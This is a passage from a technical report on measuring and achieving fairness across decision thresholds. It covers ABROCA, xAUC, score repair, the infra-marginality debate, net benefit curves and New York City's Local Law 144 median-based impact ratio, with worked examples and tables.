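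The average gap is zero only if the groups have identical score distributions, which Jiang and colleagues call strong demographic parity. Unlike in the signed measures, gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out, but the average doesn't show which group is behind. Becker and colleagues therefore report how much of the total comes from thresholds at which each group does worse. They trained two models on German Credit, a small dataset of 1,000 borrowers, first with sex as an input and then without it. Removing sex reduced the average TPR gap from 0.083 to 0.048. Nearly all of the gap disadvantaged women in the first model and favoured them in the second, although the second gap was small enough to be due to chance.

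### Which summaries change when scores are rescaled

Squaring every score between 0 and 1 leaves everyone in the same order, so it doesn't change AUC, ABROCA, xAUC or the measures of Borkan and colleagues. It does change the Wasserstein distance. In the example with six people, squaring the scores raises the distance from 0.20 to 0.23, and taking square roots lowers it to 0.14.

The average also depends on the range of thresholds. In the shifted example, the average TPR gap is 0.05 over thresholds from −4 to 6 but 0.10 from −1 to 4, because the wider range includes many thresholds at which both groups have nearly the same TPR.

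Becker and colleagues warn that a developer could hide a gap by stretching the parts of the score scale where the groups have similar rates and compressing the parts where they differ. Their standardised version prevents this by weighting each threshold by how many people have scores there. The result is the expected gap when the cutoff is a randomly chosen person's score. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

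The two kinds of weighting can lead to different conclusions. For a logistic regression on the Adult census data, Becker and colleagues report these average gaps between women and men:

| Weighting of thresholds | Average TPR gap | Average FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal along the score scale | 0.161 | 0.118 |
| By number of people | 0.107 | 0.164 |

With equal weights, the main problem seems to be that the model misses high-earning women. When thresholds are weighted by population, the larger gap is in false positives. Most people in the Adult dataset have low scores, so the second method gives more weight to low thresholds. Neither method reflects the thresholds a lender or employer would use.

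### The summaries side by side

In every row of the table below, the privileged group's scores centre on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, with a standard deviation of 1. Only the unprivileged group's scores change between rows. The last three columns cover only truly positive people.

| Unprivileged group's scores | AUC difference | ABROCA | xAUC difference | Average equality gap | Wasserstein distance | Largest TPR gap |
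|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All half a point lower (centres −0.5 and 1.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.106 | −0.138 | 0.50 | −0.197 |
| Classes closer together (0.5 and 1.5) | −0.161 | 0.161 | 0 | −0.138 | 0.50 | −0.197 |
| Positives more spread out (0 and 2, standard deviation of positives 1.5) | −0.055 | 0.057 | −0.055 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.097 and +0.097 |
| Positives higher and more spread out (0 and 2.55, standard deviation of positives 1.5) | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | +0.120 | 0.62 | +0.224 |

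The fourth row has the largest TPR gap, at a shared threshold of about 2.9, but its AUC and xAUC differences are both zero. An analyst who reported only those two differences would find no disparity. The Wasserstein distance is positive in every row, but it isn't a reliable guide to the largest gap. In the third row, the distance is 80% as large as in the first, while the largest gap is half as large, because smaller gaps extend over a wider range of thresholds.

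The measures disagree in the same way on real data. For COMPAS, Becker and colleagues measured an ABROCA of 0.016, which was not statistically significant, but the area between the two cross-group ROC curves was 0.273 (the xAUCs are the areas under these curves). With thresholds weighted by population, the average TPR and FPR gaps were 0.161 and 0.154.

On Adult, ABROCA was 0.050 and almost entirely in women's favour, meaning the model separated high earners from low earners better among women than among men. Yet women had lower true and false positive rates than men at every shared threshold. When Becker and colleagues removed sex from the model's inputs, the average gap in true positive rates fell from 0.107 to 0.069, but ABROCA only changed from 0.050 to 0.051. A developer who used only ABROCA would have concluded that removing sex did not make the model fairer.

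### Choosing a summary for an audit

Dang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Eedi, a dataset of 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions. They compared pupils whose families' low income entitled them to free school meals or extra funding with other pupils. These are the results for four types of neural network:

| Model | Overall AUC | ABROCA | AUC difference | Larger of the TPR and FPR gaps at a cutoff of 0.5 |
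|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.090 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.092 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.090 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | −0.023 | 0.089 |

AKT is the most accurate model and has the largest ABROCA, but the gap at a cutoff of 0.5 is almost the same for all four models. Dang and colleagues therefore rely on ABROCA, because it distinguishes between the models. However, the gap at the cutoff is four to five times as large as ABROCA. Much of this gap probably arises because poorer pupils have lower scores, a difference that comparing ROC curves leaves out. If a tutoring system uses one cutoff to decide when pupils have mastered a skill, the nine-point gap affects them.

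The same limitation affects how we interpret attempts to reduce bias. Dang and colleagues tested reweighing and adversarial training, which penalises a model if another network can infer pupils' groups from its internal features. They report that both methods left ABROCA essentially unchanged wherever they preserved accuracy. In those cases, neither method narrowed the gap in ranking accuracy between poorer pupils and other pupils, but the methods may still have brought the two groups' scores closer together.

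Differences in group AUC are better suited to systems that serve each person separately. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a measure, which LinkedIn had designed but not yet put into production. It would flag any racial or ethnic group of users whose AUC is below the overall AUC by more than a set tolerance. In production, LinkedIn instead compares how well its systems order the recommendations that each group sees. The people who see these recommendations are not competing for places above a shared cutoff, so a shift in one group's scores matters less than it would for job applicants.

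LinkedIn uses members' surnames and locations to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group, and counts each member partly towards every group. Osoba and colleagues warn that this method pulls measured gaps towards zero when many members have names and locations that are common to several groups.

Using the overall AUC as the benchmark could also make the test more lenient, because the overall AUC includes comparisons between members of different groups. In the shifted example, if the groups are the same size and have equal base rates, the overall AUC is 0.915. Each group's own AUC is higher, at 0.921, so neither would trigger a warning.

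## Can groups be treated equally at every threshold, and should they be?

A developer can aim for parity across all thresholds as well as measure how far a model is from it. If the model achieves parity, an organisation could move its cutoff without opening a gap between groups.

Equal treatment at every threshold has two versions. Strong demographic parity requires the groups to have equal selection rates at every threshold, which makes the score statistically independent of group membership. Equalized odds at every threshold requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which makes the score independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome.

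### Parity at one threshold does not carry over to others

A bank may commission a credit score before it knows what cutoff it will use, because the amount of risk it is willing to take varies. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a score treats two groups equally at one cutoff but not at another. At a cutoff of 0.72, the bank turns away 20% of creditworthy clients in each group, but it also accepts about a quarter of the bad borrowers, which may be more than it can afford. If it raises the cutoff to 0.85, it turns away 30% of creditworthy clients in one group and 60% in the other.

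Correcting scores at one threshold can widen the gaps between groups at others. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that adds a constant to every score in a group, chosen so that selection rates match at a threshold of 0.5. The method reduced the disparity at 0.5 from 0.135 to 0.018 on records from a bank's marketing campaign, with customers in five age groups. But the gap averaged over all thresholds and summed over pairs of age groups rose from 0.61 to 1.06. Adding a constant shifts a group's whole score distribution without changing its shape, so groups that match at one threshold can end up further apart at others.

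### What different base rates rule out

If two groups have equal TPRs and FPRs but different base rates, the gap between their selection rates is proportional to TPR − FPR. The gap is zero at every threshold only if TPR always equals FPR, in which case the score is no better than chance. When base rates differ, a useful score can therefore satisfy strong demographic parity or equalized odds at every threshold, but not both.

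Calibration conflicts with each of them. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, which rules out strong demographic parity when base rates differ. The proof for equalized odds takes four steps:

1. If the groups have equal TPRs at every threshold, truly positive people have the same score distribution in both groups, with density g(s). If the groups have equal FPRs at every threshold, the same holds for truly negative people, with density h(s).
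2. By Bayes' theorem, people with score s in a group with base rate π have odds of being truly positive equal to π/(1 − π) × g(s)/h(s).
3. Calibration requires these odds to be s/(1 − s) in both groups.
4. The ratio g(s)/h(s) is the same in both groups, so π/(1 − π) must be the same too, and the base rates must be equal.

The employer's base rates of 0.25 for the unprivileged group and 0.50 for the privileged group give prior odds of 1/3 and 1. For a score of 0.4 to be calibrated in both groups, it must be twice as common among positives as among negatives in the unprivileged group, but two thirds as common in the privileged group. The groups' score distributions therefore can't match in both classes.

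The one exception is perfect prediction. If every score is 0 or 1 and correct, the odds in the proof are zero or infinite, and both groups have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 whatever their base rates. With any other calibrated score, groups with different base rates must differ in TPR or FPR somewhere on the curve.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a stronger result, which Corbett-Davies and Goel summarise. Let m₁ be the average score of truly positive people and m₀ the average score of truly negative people, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration gives π = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀, which rearranges to

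π/(1 − π) = m₀/(1 − m₁)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect. m₁ is also the average TPR over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and m₀ is the average FPR. So if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the gaps between the groups can't average out to zero for both TPR and FPR. For example, if suitable candidates had an average score of 0.7 in both of the employer's groups, unsuitable ones would have to average 0.10 in the unprivileged group and 0.30 in the privileged group.

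These results rule out exact parity, but small gaps may be achievable. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) presents a method that lets developers set a tolerance for each measure. On COMPAS and US census income data, the resulting classifiers simultaneously had approximately equal selection rates, error rates and predictive values, and lost little more accuracy than necessary. They give each group its own thresholds and sometimes choose between two thresholds at random. But each solution covers a single operating point, so an organisation that moved its cutoff would need a new solution.

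### Moving both groups to a common distribution

The most direct way to achieve strong demographic parity is to replace each person's score with the score at the same rank in a common distribution. The earlier example with six people shows how this works. Averaging the two groups' scores at each rank gives the common distribution. A developer can also stop halfway:

| Group and rank | Original score | Half repair | Full repair |
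|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged, lowest | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Unprivileged, middle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Unprivileged, highest | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Privileged, lowest | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Privileged, middle | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Privileged, highest | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.75 |

Full repair closes the gap in selection rates at every threshold, and half repair halves the average gap from 0.2 to 0.1.

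Jiang and colleagues choose the common score distribution that changes the fewest decisions, averaged over thresholds. When two groups differ in size, this leaves the larger group's scores unchanged and adjusts the smaller group's scores to match the larger group's distribution. Averaging the groups' scores by rank changes somewhat more decisions but spreads the changes over both groups.

They tested two ways of using this idea. One adjusts the scores of a finished model and needs to know each person's group. The other adds a penalty during training, and one version of it makes no use of group membership once the model is in operation. These are the results on the Adult census data, with four groups defined by race and sex:

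| Method | Error at a cutoff of 0.5 | Average error over thresholds | Average gap, added up over pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2% | 19.8% | 0.806 |
| Correction at 0.5 only | 16.5% | 28.9% | 1.058 |
| Scores adjusted after training | 17.4% | 21.4% | 0.042 |
| Training penalty, group known | 19.9% | 20.8% | 0.044 |
| Training penalty, group unknown | 23.0% | 23.3% | 0.023 |

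Adjusting the scores removed about 95% of the gap and added three percentage points to the error at a threshold of 0.5. The model in the last row has the smallest gap, but it is barely more accurate than labelling everyone a low earner, which would give an error of about 24%. Something similar probably happened on a dataset of American communities, about 30% of which count as high-crime. Both penalised models had no gap at 0.5 and an error of 31%, as they would if they gave every community the same label. Jiang and colleagues picked the settings with the smallest gap, so a milder penalty might have given a better balance between gap and error.

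Huang and colleagues use the same distance between score distributions but alter the inputs to an existing model instead of its scores. An organisation that has bought a model it can't retrain could use their method if the vendor lets it see how the model responds to small changes in the inputs.

### Partial repair

Full repair equalises selection rates, so when base rates differ it can't also equalise TPRs and FPRs. In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022), Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues therefore look for the best point along the way. The repaired score is

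(1 − λ) × original score + λ × fully repaired score

where λ runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). They prove that the average gap over thresholds is a convex function of λ, for TPR and FPR as well as for selection rates. A simple search can therefore find the best value without getting stuck at a worse one.

On census income data with race as the protected attribute, the best λ for TPR was about 0.73. This partial repair reduced the average TPR gap from 0.219 to 0.025 and the largest gap at any threshold from 0.430 to 0.068. Full repair reduced the average gap about as much, to 0.028, but the largest gap was still 0.129. Overall AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.816 with partial repair and to 0.800 with full repair.

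Results were weaker for equalized odds with sex as the protected attribute. The average gap fell from 0.035 to 0.032, which is within the variation between trials. The measure may also miss some gaps, because Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define it by adding each group's false negative rate to its false positive rate before comparing groups. If one group had a higher false negative rate than another and a false positive rate lower by the same amount, the measure would show no gap.

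Both full and partial repair keep everyone in the same order within their own group, so neither changes a group's ROC curve or AUC. The lost AUC comes entirely from comparisons between members of different groups. Equalized odds at every threshold requires the groups to have the same ROC curve, so repair can't achieve it when their curves differ. Repair can't make a score more informative about the group it predicts less well, so the only way to match the curves without better data is to make the score less informative about the other group, for example by adding random noise.

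### Parity over part of the range

Vogel and colleagues warn that requiring equalized odds at every threshold will often ruin a score's ability to rank people. They instead penalise gaps between groups at a few points in the range an organisation expects to use. Under their method, a bank that lends only to clients with high scores would ignore gaps at low cutoffs.

Small gaps between groups at the chosen points provably limit the gaps elsewhere, as long as the score distributions have no very flat or very steep stretches. The guarantee is loose. If the points are an eighth of a group apart, it allows gaps of at least 12.5 percentage points elsewhere, even in the best case.

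The method did much better than that in practice. The experiments on COMPAS and Adult penalised gaps between groups at the cutoffs that select an eighth and a quarter of one group's positives, and at the equivalent cutoffs for negatives. The groups' distributions then nearly matched throughout that range. Ranking performance hardly changed on COMPAS but dropped more noticeably on Adult.

A comparison model trained for this purpose on the Adult dataset equalised the two xAUCs, but high-earning women now tended to score above high-earning men, while low-earning men tended to score above low-earning women. The xAUCs were equal because these two gaps offset each other.

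Researchers disagree about how much benefit is generally lost by enforcing parity. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found minimal losses in practice and another that found a trade-off almost always arises. It notes that studies reporting small losses often use equalized odds or calibration as their standard, rather than equal selection rates. The paper also introduces a statistical test that auditors can use to check whether the data are consistent with an average gap below a chosen limit and a benefit above a chosen minimum.

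### Equal scores, unequal treatment

Repair treats people with the same original score differently. In the example with six people, one person in each group starts with a score of 0.6. After full repair, the unprivileged person has 0.75 and the privileged person has 0.50. A cutoff of 0.7 would now select the first and reject the second.

Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, use motor insurance data to show what equal treatment would cost each group. The predicted chance of a claim is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. Scaling premiums so that both groups pay the same on average raises women's by 5.8% and lowers men's by 3%. Groups with equal averages can still differ at particular thresholds, so Charpentier and colleagues prefer to move both groups to a common distribution.

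They also cite two US Supreme Court justices to illustrate the moral disagreement. Harry Blackmun wrote in 1978 that "in order to treat some persons equally, we must treat them differently". John Roberts argued in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race.

### The infra-marginality objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal even if a developer can achieve them. Their example is a judge who decides whether to detain defendants before trial, and the argument runs as follows:

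1. A good decision weighs costs against benefits. Detaining someone who has a probability r of committing a violent crime brings an expected benefit of r × b, where b is the value of preventing the crime, at a cost of c. Detention is worthwhile if r is greater than c/b.
2. If b and c are the same for everyone, the threshold c/b should be the same for everyone.
3. Groups usually have different distributions of risk.
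4. Error rates depend on the whole distribution, so a common threshold produces different error rates, even if every estimate of risk is exact.
5. A gap in error rates is therefore not evidence of a double standard, and removing it usually requires one.

They illustrate the last step with their model of violent rearrest in Broward County. Suppose the right threshold is 25%, meaning society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. The best way to equalise false positive rates is to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text reverses these two figures, but only the order given here narrows the gap, and it fits the discussion that follows in that text.) With these thresholds, a judge would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

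Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups lose, because white defendants face too strict a threshold and, if most violence occurs within communities, Black communities suffer most of the harm from releasing high-risk Black defendants. In a longer 2023 version, written with three more authors, they conclude that common definitions of fairness typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that an alternative does better on every goal considered.

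*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) shows another way a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. In one simulated dataset, a constraint meant to equalise false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) raised the rate in both groups.

The problem also affects tests of human decisions. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of police stops in North Carolina. If officers search everyone whose chance of carrying contraband is above 10%, the share of searches that find something can still differ between groups, because one group may have more people far above 10%.

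### Replies to the objection

The argument is valid, so its critics must dispute the premises or show that a real system does not satisfy them. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves doubt that costs are always the same for everyone. They cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq on the possibility that detaining Black defendants does more social harm, which could justify a higher threshold for them. A lender might also set different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because a diverse student body benefits all its students. But in each case the reason for separate thresholds is a particular cost or benefit, and those thresholds need not equalise error rates.

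Recorded outcomes may also be biased. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, and police catch 75% of the offenders in one group but only 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 15% and 10%. If nothing else affects who gets caught, a 25% risk of arrest corresponds to a 33% risk of offending in the first group and a 50% risk in the second. Using the same arrest-risk threshold for both groups therefore applies a double standard to their risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution. They note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because they believe police record these more evenly.

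Biased records are a better argument for strong demographic parity than for equalized odds. Error rates are calculated from these records, so equalising them can preserve the bias. Selection rates don't depend on recorded outcomes. In this example, equal selection rates would match the groups' equal rates of offending. An analyst who can't observe the true rates has to judge how much of a recorded difference is real.

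A common threshold can also be unfair if the score is poor, and even a calibrated score can be poor. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its scores on applicants' postcodes and ignores their income and credit history. Suppose half the minority applicants in an area have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and half have a 50% chance. The bank gives all of them a score of 0.7, which is calibrated because 70% of them would repay. At a cutoff of 0.8 it rejects them all, although a score based on all the information would have accepted 64% of those who would repay. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

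Measuring true positive rates across cutoffs could expose this bank at 0.8, but not at 0.6, where it accepts all the same applicants. Error rates are therefore a useful but unreliable warning sign. The surest check is to see whether the bank has ignored information that would improve its predictions.

Ignoring group membership can also be careless. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Using the same cutoff for both would flag women at a lower risk of reoffending than men, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Applying the same standard of risk to everyone can therefore require a model to use group membership, as repair does.

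The most fundamental reply is that errors burden people whatever their cause. Vogel and colleagues call the gap in their lending example "blatantly unfair". Creditworthy applicants in one group are twice as likely to be refused as those in the other, and explaining the gap statistically doesn't lessen the burden on them. Defenders of a common threshold can answer that the bank doesn't know who is creditworthy when it decides. If its scores are accurate, it can accept more creditworthy applicants from the disadvantaged group only by lending to people who are more likely to default than some of those it refuses in the other group.

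The disagreement is about whether a fair system should give the same treatment to people with the same risk at the time of the decision or to people with the same outcome afterwards. Statistical analysis can't resolve this, but the choice can matter less when better information improves predictions, because fewer people in any group suffer an error. With perfect predictions, the two standards lead to the same decisions.

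## Which thresholds should count, and how to report them

Researchers disagree about how much of the threshold range a fairness measure should cover. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that it should cover the whole score distribution when nobody knows the cutoff in advance, because a gap may appear only at some thresholds. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) instead judge medical risk scores at the cutoffs that suit the treatment.

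The main objection to a full sweep is that it gives weight to cutoffs nobody would use. Averages do have this problem. In the earlier example of shifted scores, the average TPR gap is 0.05 over thresholds from −4 to 6, but 0.18 over thresholds from 1 to 2.5. The objection is weaker against a plot, because readers who know which thresholds matter can ignore the ends.

Defenders of the sweep reply that cutoffs change after deployment, and some do. British police chiefs, for example, raised their face-search cutoff and reversed the change a month later. Cutoffs also differ between users, so a vendor can't test only one. A developer could also choose a cutoff to pass an audit. In Raghavan and Kim's example, a small shift in the cutoff turns a failing ratio into a passing one, although the example doesn't show how often firms do this.

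These are good reasons to examine more than one cutoff, but they don't justify giving equal weight to cutoffs that select nearly everyone or nearly no one. An analyst needs a plausible range of cutoffs, which can be based on how harmful each kind of error is, the number of places available or the settings that users choose.

### Thresholds from the costs of errors

Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. If the score is calibrated, selecting someone with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c_FP, and rejecting them has an expected cost of s × c_FN. Selection is the cheaper choice when

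s > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose the employer loses $3,000 on each unsuitable person it takes on for a trial and $7,000 on each good candidate it turns away. The best cutoff is 3,000/(3,000 + 7,000) = 0.3. At a cutoff of 0.5, the employer turns away 100 good candidates and takes on 90 unsuitable ones, at a cost of $970,000. At 0.3, it turns away 30 good candidates and takes on 210 unsuitable ones, at a cost of $840,000.

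*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* points out that the usual default cutoff of 0.5 is optimal only if the two errors cost the same. An employer who thinks a missed candidate costs between 1 and 2.3 times as much as a failed trial has a plausible range of cutoffs from about 0.3 to 0.5.

In medicine, the benefit of treatment often depends on the patient's risk. Pfohl and colleagues studied ten-year risk scores for heart attack and stroke, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. They assume that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, which they estimate at 27.5%, and that the harm of treatment doesn't vary with risk. Clinical guidelines use cutoffs of 7.5% and 20%. Treatment lowers a 7.5% risk by 2.1 percentage points and a 20% risk by 5.5 points. Choosing between the cutoffs means deciding how large a reduction outweighs the harm. Patients may reasonably disagree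 about that, so 7.5% to 20% is a sensible range of thresholds to plot.

An analyst who picks the cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy also chooses a cost ratio, often without noticing. For a calibrated score, that cutoff equals the base rate π. By the cost rule that Menon and Williamson use, it is the best choice only if

c_FN/c_FP = (1 − π)/π

With the employer's base rate of 40%, a missed good candidate counts as much as 1.5 failed trials. In the medical expenditure tutorial, where the base rate is 17%, a missed patient counts as much as 4.9 unnecessary offers of care. If the base rate fell to 10%, a missed patient would count as much as 9 unnecessary offers, even though missing a patient would do no more harm than before.

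The ratio differs between groups too. When the employer calculates balanced accuracy separately for each group, a missed candidate counts as much as three failed trials in the unprivileged group but only one in the privileged group.

The cost rule requires scores that are calibrated in every group. *Designing equitable algorithms* illustrates this with diabetes screening, where a model that ignores race and ethnicity gives inaccurate risk estimates for some groups. Using that model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and would screen about 9% of white patients at an expected net cost. When a score is miscalibrated but still rises with risk, Pfohl and colleagues adjust the cutoff. For example, if patients with a score of 10% have a 7.5% risk, the right cutoff for a target risk of 7.5% is a score of 10%.

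### Net benefit instead of balanced accuracy

Net benefit is a measure of performance that states the cost ratio openly:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people, and t is the threshold that the costs imply. The factor t/(1 − t) equals c_FP/c_FN, so it converts false positives into the equivalent number of lost true positives.

With t = 0.3, the employer's net benefit is 0.370 − 0.210 × 3/7 = 0.280 at a cutoff of 0.3 and 0.300 − 0.090 × 3/7 = 0.261 at a cutoff of 0.5. The difference is worth about 19 good candidates per 1,000 applicants, or the $130,000 saved in the earlier calculation. Balanced accuracy, however, is higher at the cutoff of 0.5 (0.80) than at 0.3 (0.79).

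A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, and the assumed harm of a false positive relative to a false negative changes with the threshold. It shows at which thresholds using the model is better than selecting everyone or no one. At t = 0.3, selecting all the employer's applicants has a net benefit of 0.143, and selecting none has a net benefit of zero.

An analyst can calculate how much miscalibration lowers net benefit. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) separates out a calibration term: the share of people selected, divided by 1 − t, times the difference between their actual rate of positives and their average score. If the scores of the 580 applicants above 0.3 were five percentage points too high on average, net benefit would be about 0.04 lower than the scores imply (0.58/0.7 × 0.05). Calculating this term for each group shows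 whether miscalibration lowers net benefit more in one group than in another.

Net benefit can also show whether a change of cutoff helps both groups. With t = 0.3, lowering the employer's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 raises net benefit from 0.118 to 0.132 in the unprivileged group and from 0.357 to 0.379 in the privileged group. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret, because net benefit can't exceed the base rate, which is 0.25 in the unprivileged group and 0.50 in the privileged group.

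*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) adds that treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, even if one group is much sicker. The paper proposes weighting the formula by how much treatment helps and allowing each group its own weight and threshold.

Pfohl and colleagues used net benefit to test fairness methods on insurance records of 5.8 million patients. They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group and with several methods that penalise unequal performance or focus on the worst-served group. After they adjusted the cutoffs for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

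A strong penalty on differences in true and false positive rates made those rates nearly equal across racial and ethnic groups, but it also pushed risk estimates towards the average and lowered net benefit in every group. Adjusting the cutoffs recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the gaps in error rates returned and were about as large as under ordinary training, or larger.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that judging fairness in health care by equal error rates is likely to mislead. They assume that the records measure disease equally well in every group and that anyone above the cutoff can have treatment. The hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied met neither condition, since its score predicted costs instead of illness and its places were limited. The statin results also depend on reweighting the patients whose ten-year outcome is known, because about 82% left the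 insurer, started statins or died before it could be observed.

Net benefit also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. A doctor and a patient both want the right treatment, but the employer's $7,000 includes only its own loss from turning away a good candidate. Adding the candidate's loss would lower the best cutoff.

### Fixed places and users' settings

An organisation with a fixed number of places selects the highest scorers until the places run out. If an employer can interview 100 of 1,000 applicants, its cutoff is the score of the hundredth-highest scorer, regardless of how serious each kind of error is. The range of plausible cutoffs then depends on how the numbers of places and applicants vary. With 80 to 120 places and 700 to 1,300 applicants, the selection rate could range from about 6% to 17%. The analyst should plot fairness against the selection rate, because the cutoff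 score will change with each round of applications.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a shortage of places can affect groups unequally even when the score is calibrated and everyone faces the same cutoff. Suppose the costs justify a cutoff of 0.3, but the employer has only 390 places, which raises the cutoff to 0.5. The shortage excludes 25% of the suitable unprivileged candidates and 15% of the suitable privileged ones. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that the people affected help decide how to handle such conflicts.

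A vendor whose customers set their own cutoffs can use its records to choose the range of cutoffs to test. It could weight each cutoff by the number of people it was applied to. Many customers may have kept the default, and a new customer may want a stricter cutoff, so the vendor should also test somewhat beyond the highest and lowest cutoffs on record.

### Averages over part of the range

Once the range is known, an analyst can average the gap over that range alone, and the result can differ greatly from ABROCA. In the earlier example of crossing ROC curves, ABROCA was only 0.023. The average gap over false positive rates from 0 to 1%, the range that matters to the bank's fraud team, is about 0.21, nine times as large.

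Partial averages use less data, so they are noisier. If each group has 1,000 truly negative people, only the ten highest-scoring of them in each group determine the thresholds in this range. An analyst could also choose a range where the classifier happens to look fair, just as a developer can choose a favourable cutoff. Fixing the range before looking at the test results guards against this.

### New York City's median rule

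Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's scoring rate to get the impact ratio.

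The rule, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no pass mark. According to Filippi and colleagues, an earlier draft compared average scores instead.

With a median threshold, developers can't change the result by rescaling scores or choosing a convenient cutoff. The ratio is also fairly precise, because half the sample lies above the median. But few employers interview half their applicants, and groups that match at the median can differ greatly near the top.

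Suppose 500 people from each group apply, and scores in both groups are normally distributed around 50. The standard deviation is 8 in the unprivileged group and 12 in the privileged group:

| Share of all applicants selected | Unprivileged people selected | Privileged people selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the median rule) | 250 | 250 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 104 | 146 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 28 | 72 | 0.39 |
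| 5% | 9 | 41 | 0.22 |

The audit of this tool's scores would report an impact ratio of 1.00, but an employer who interviewed the top 10% would select privileged applicants at more than 2.5 times the rate of unprivileged ones.

Holistic AI, where Filippi and colleagues work, warned the city of a similar problem before it adopted the rule. In a comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, it wrote that scores in two clusters could make the metric misleading. For instance, if half of one group scores around 20 and half around 80, while the other group scores around 50, both groups have the same median, but a high cutoff selects almost exclusively from the first group.

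Filippi and colleagues also found the problem in real data. A recruitment company had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and passed those with at least 50 points out of 100. The researchers checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, which gave 20 cases, and applied the four-fifths rule at both the median and the company's cutoff. The verdicts differed for at least one group in four cases:

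| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

In three of these cases, the median did not reveal a ratio below 0.8 at the cutoff in use. The first was a near tie, and in the second the median was below 0.8 but the ratio at the company's cutoff was not. So the median can mislead in either direction, although it gave the same result as the real cutoff in the other 16 cases.

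Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is the average impact ratio over every possible share of candidates rejected, and the other is the proportion of those shares at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under model 3, the average was 0.74, and the ratio was at least 0.8 over only 33% of the range.

Both measures, as calculated in the study, give half their weight to cutoffs that select more than half the applicants, which few employers would use. The researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to likely cutoffs could greatly improve the measures, and that an analyst who knows the actual cutoff should test that one. A simpler amendment to the city's rule would require ratios at several selection rates, such as 50%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

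The rule also does little to account for sampling error. DCWP's worked example has 168 applicants, of whom four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored below it, the ratio would have been 0.67. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

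An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several companies if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The median of the pooled data may be far from the cutoff any one company uses. Combining data from different jobs may also hide gaps. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) describes a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits yet still discriminate by race and role.

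### Enforcement in New York and Washington

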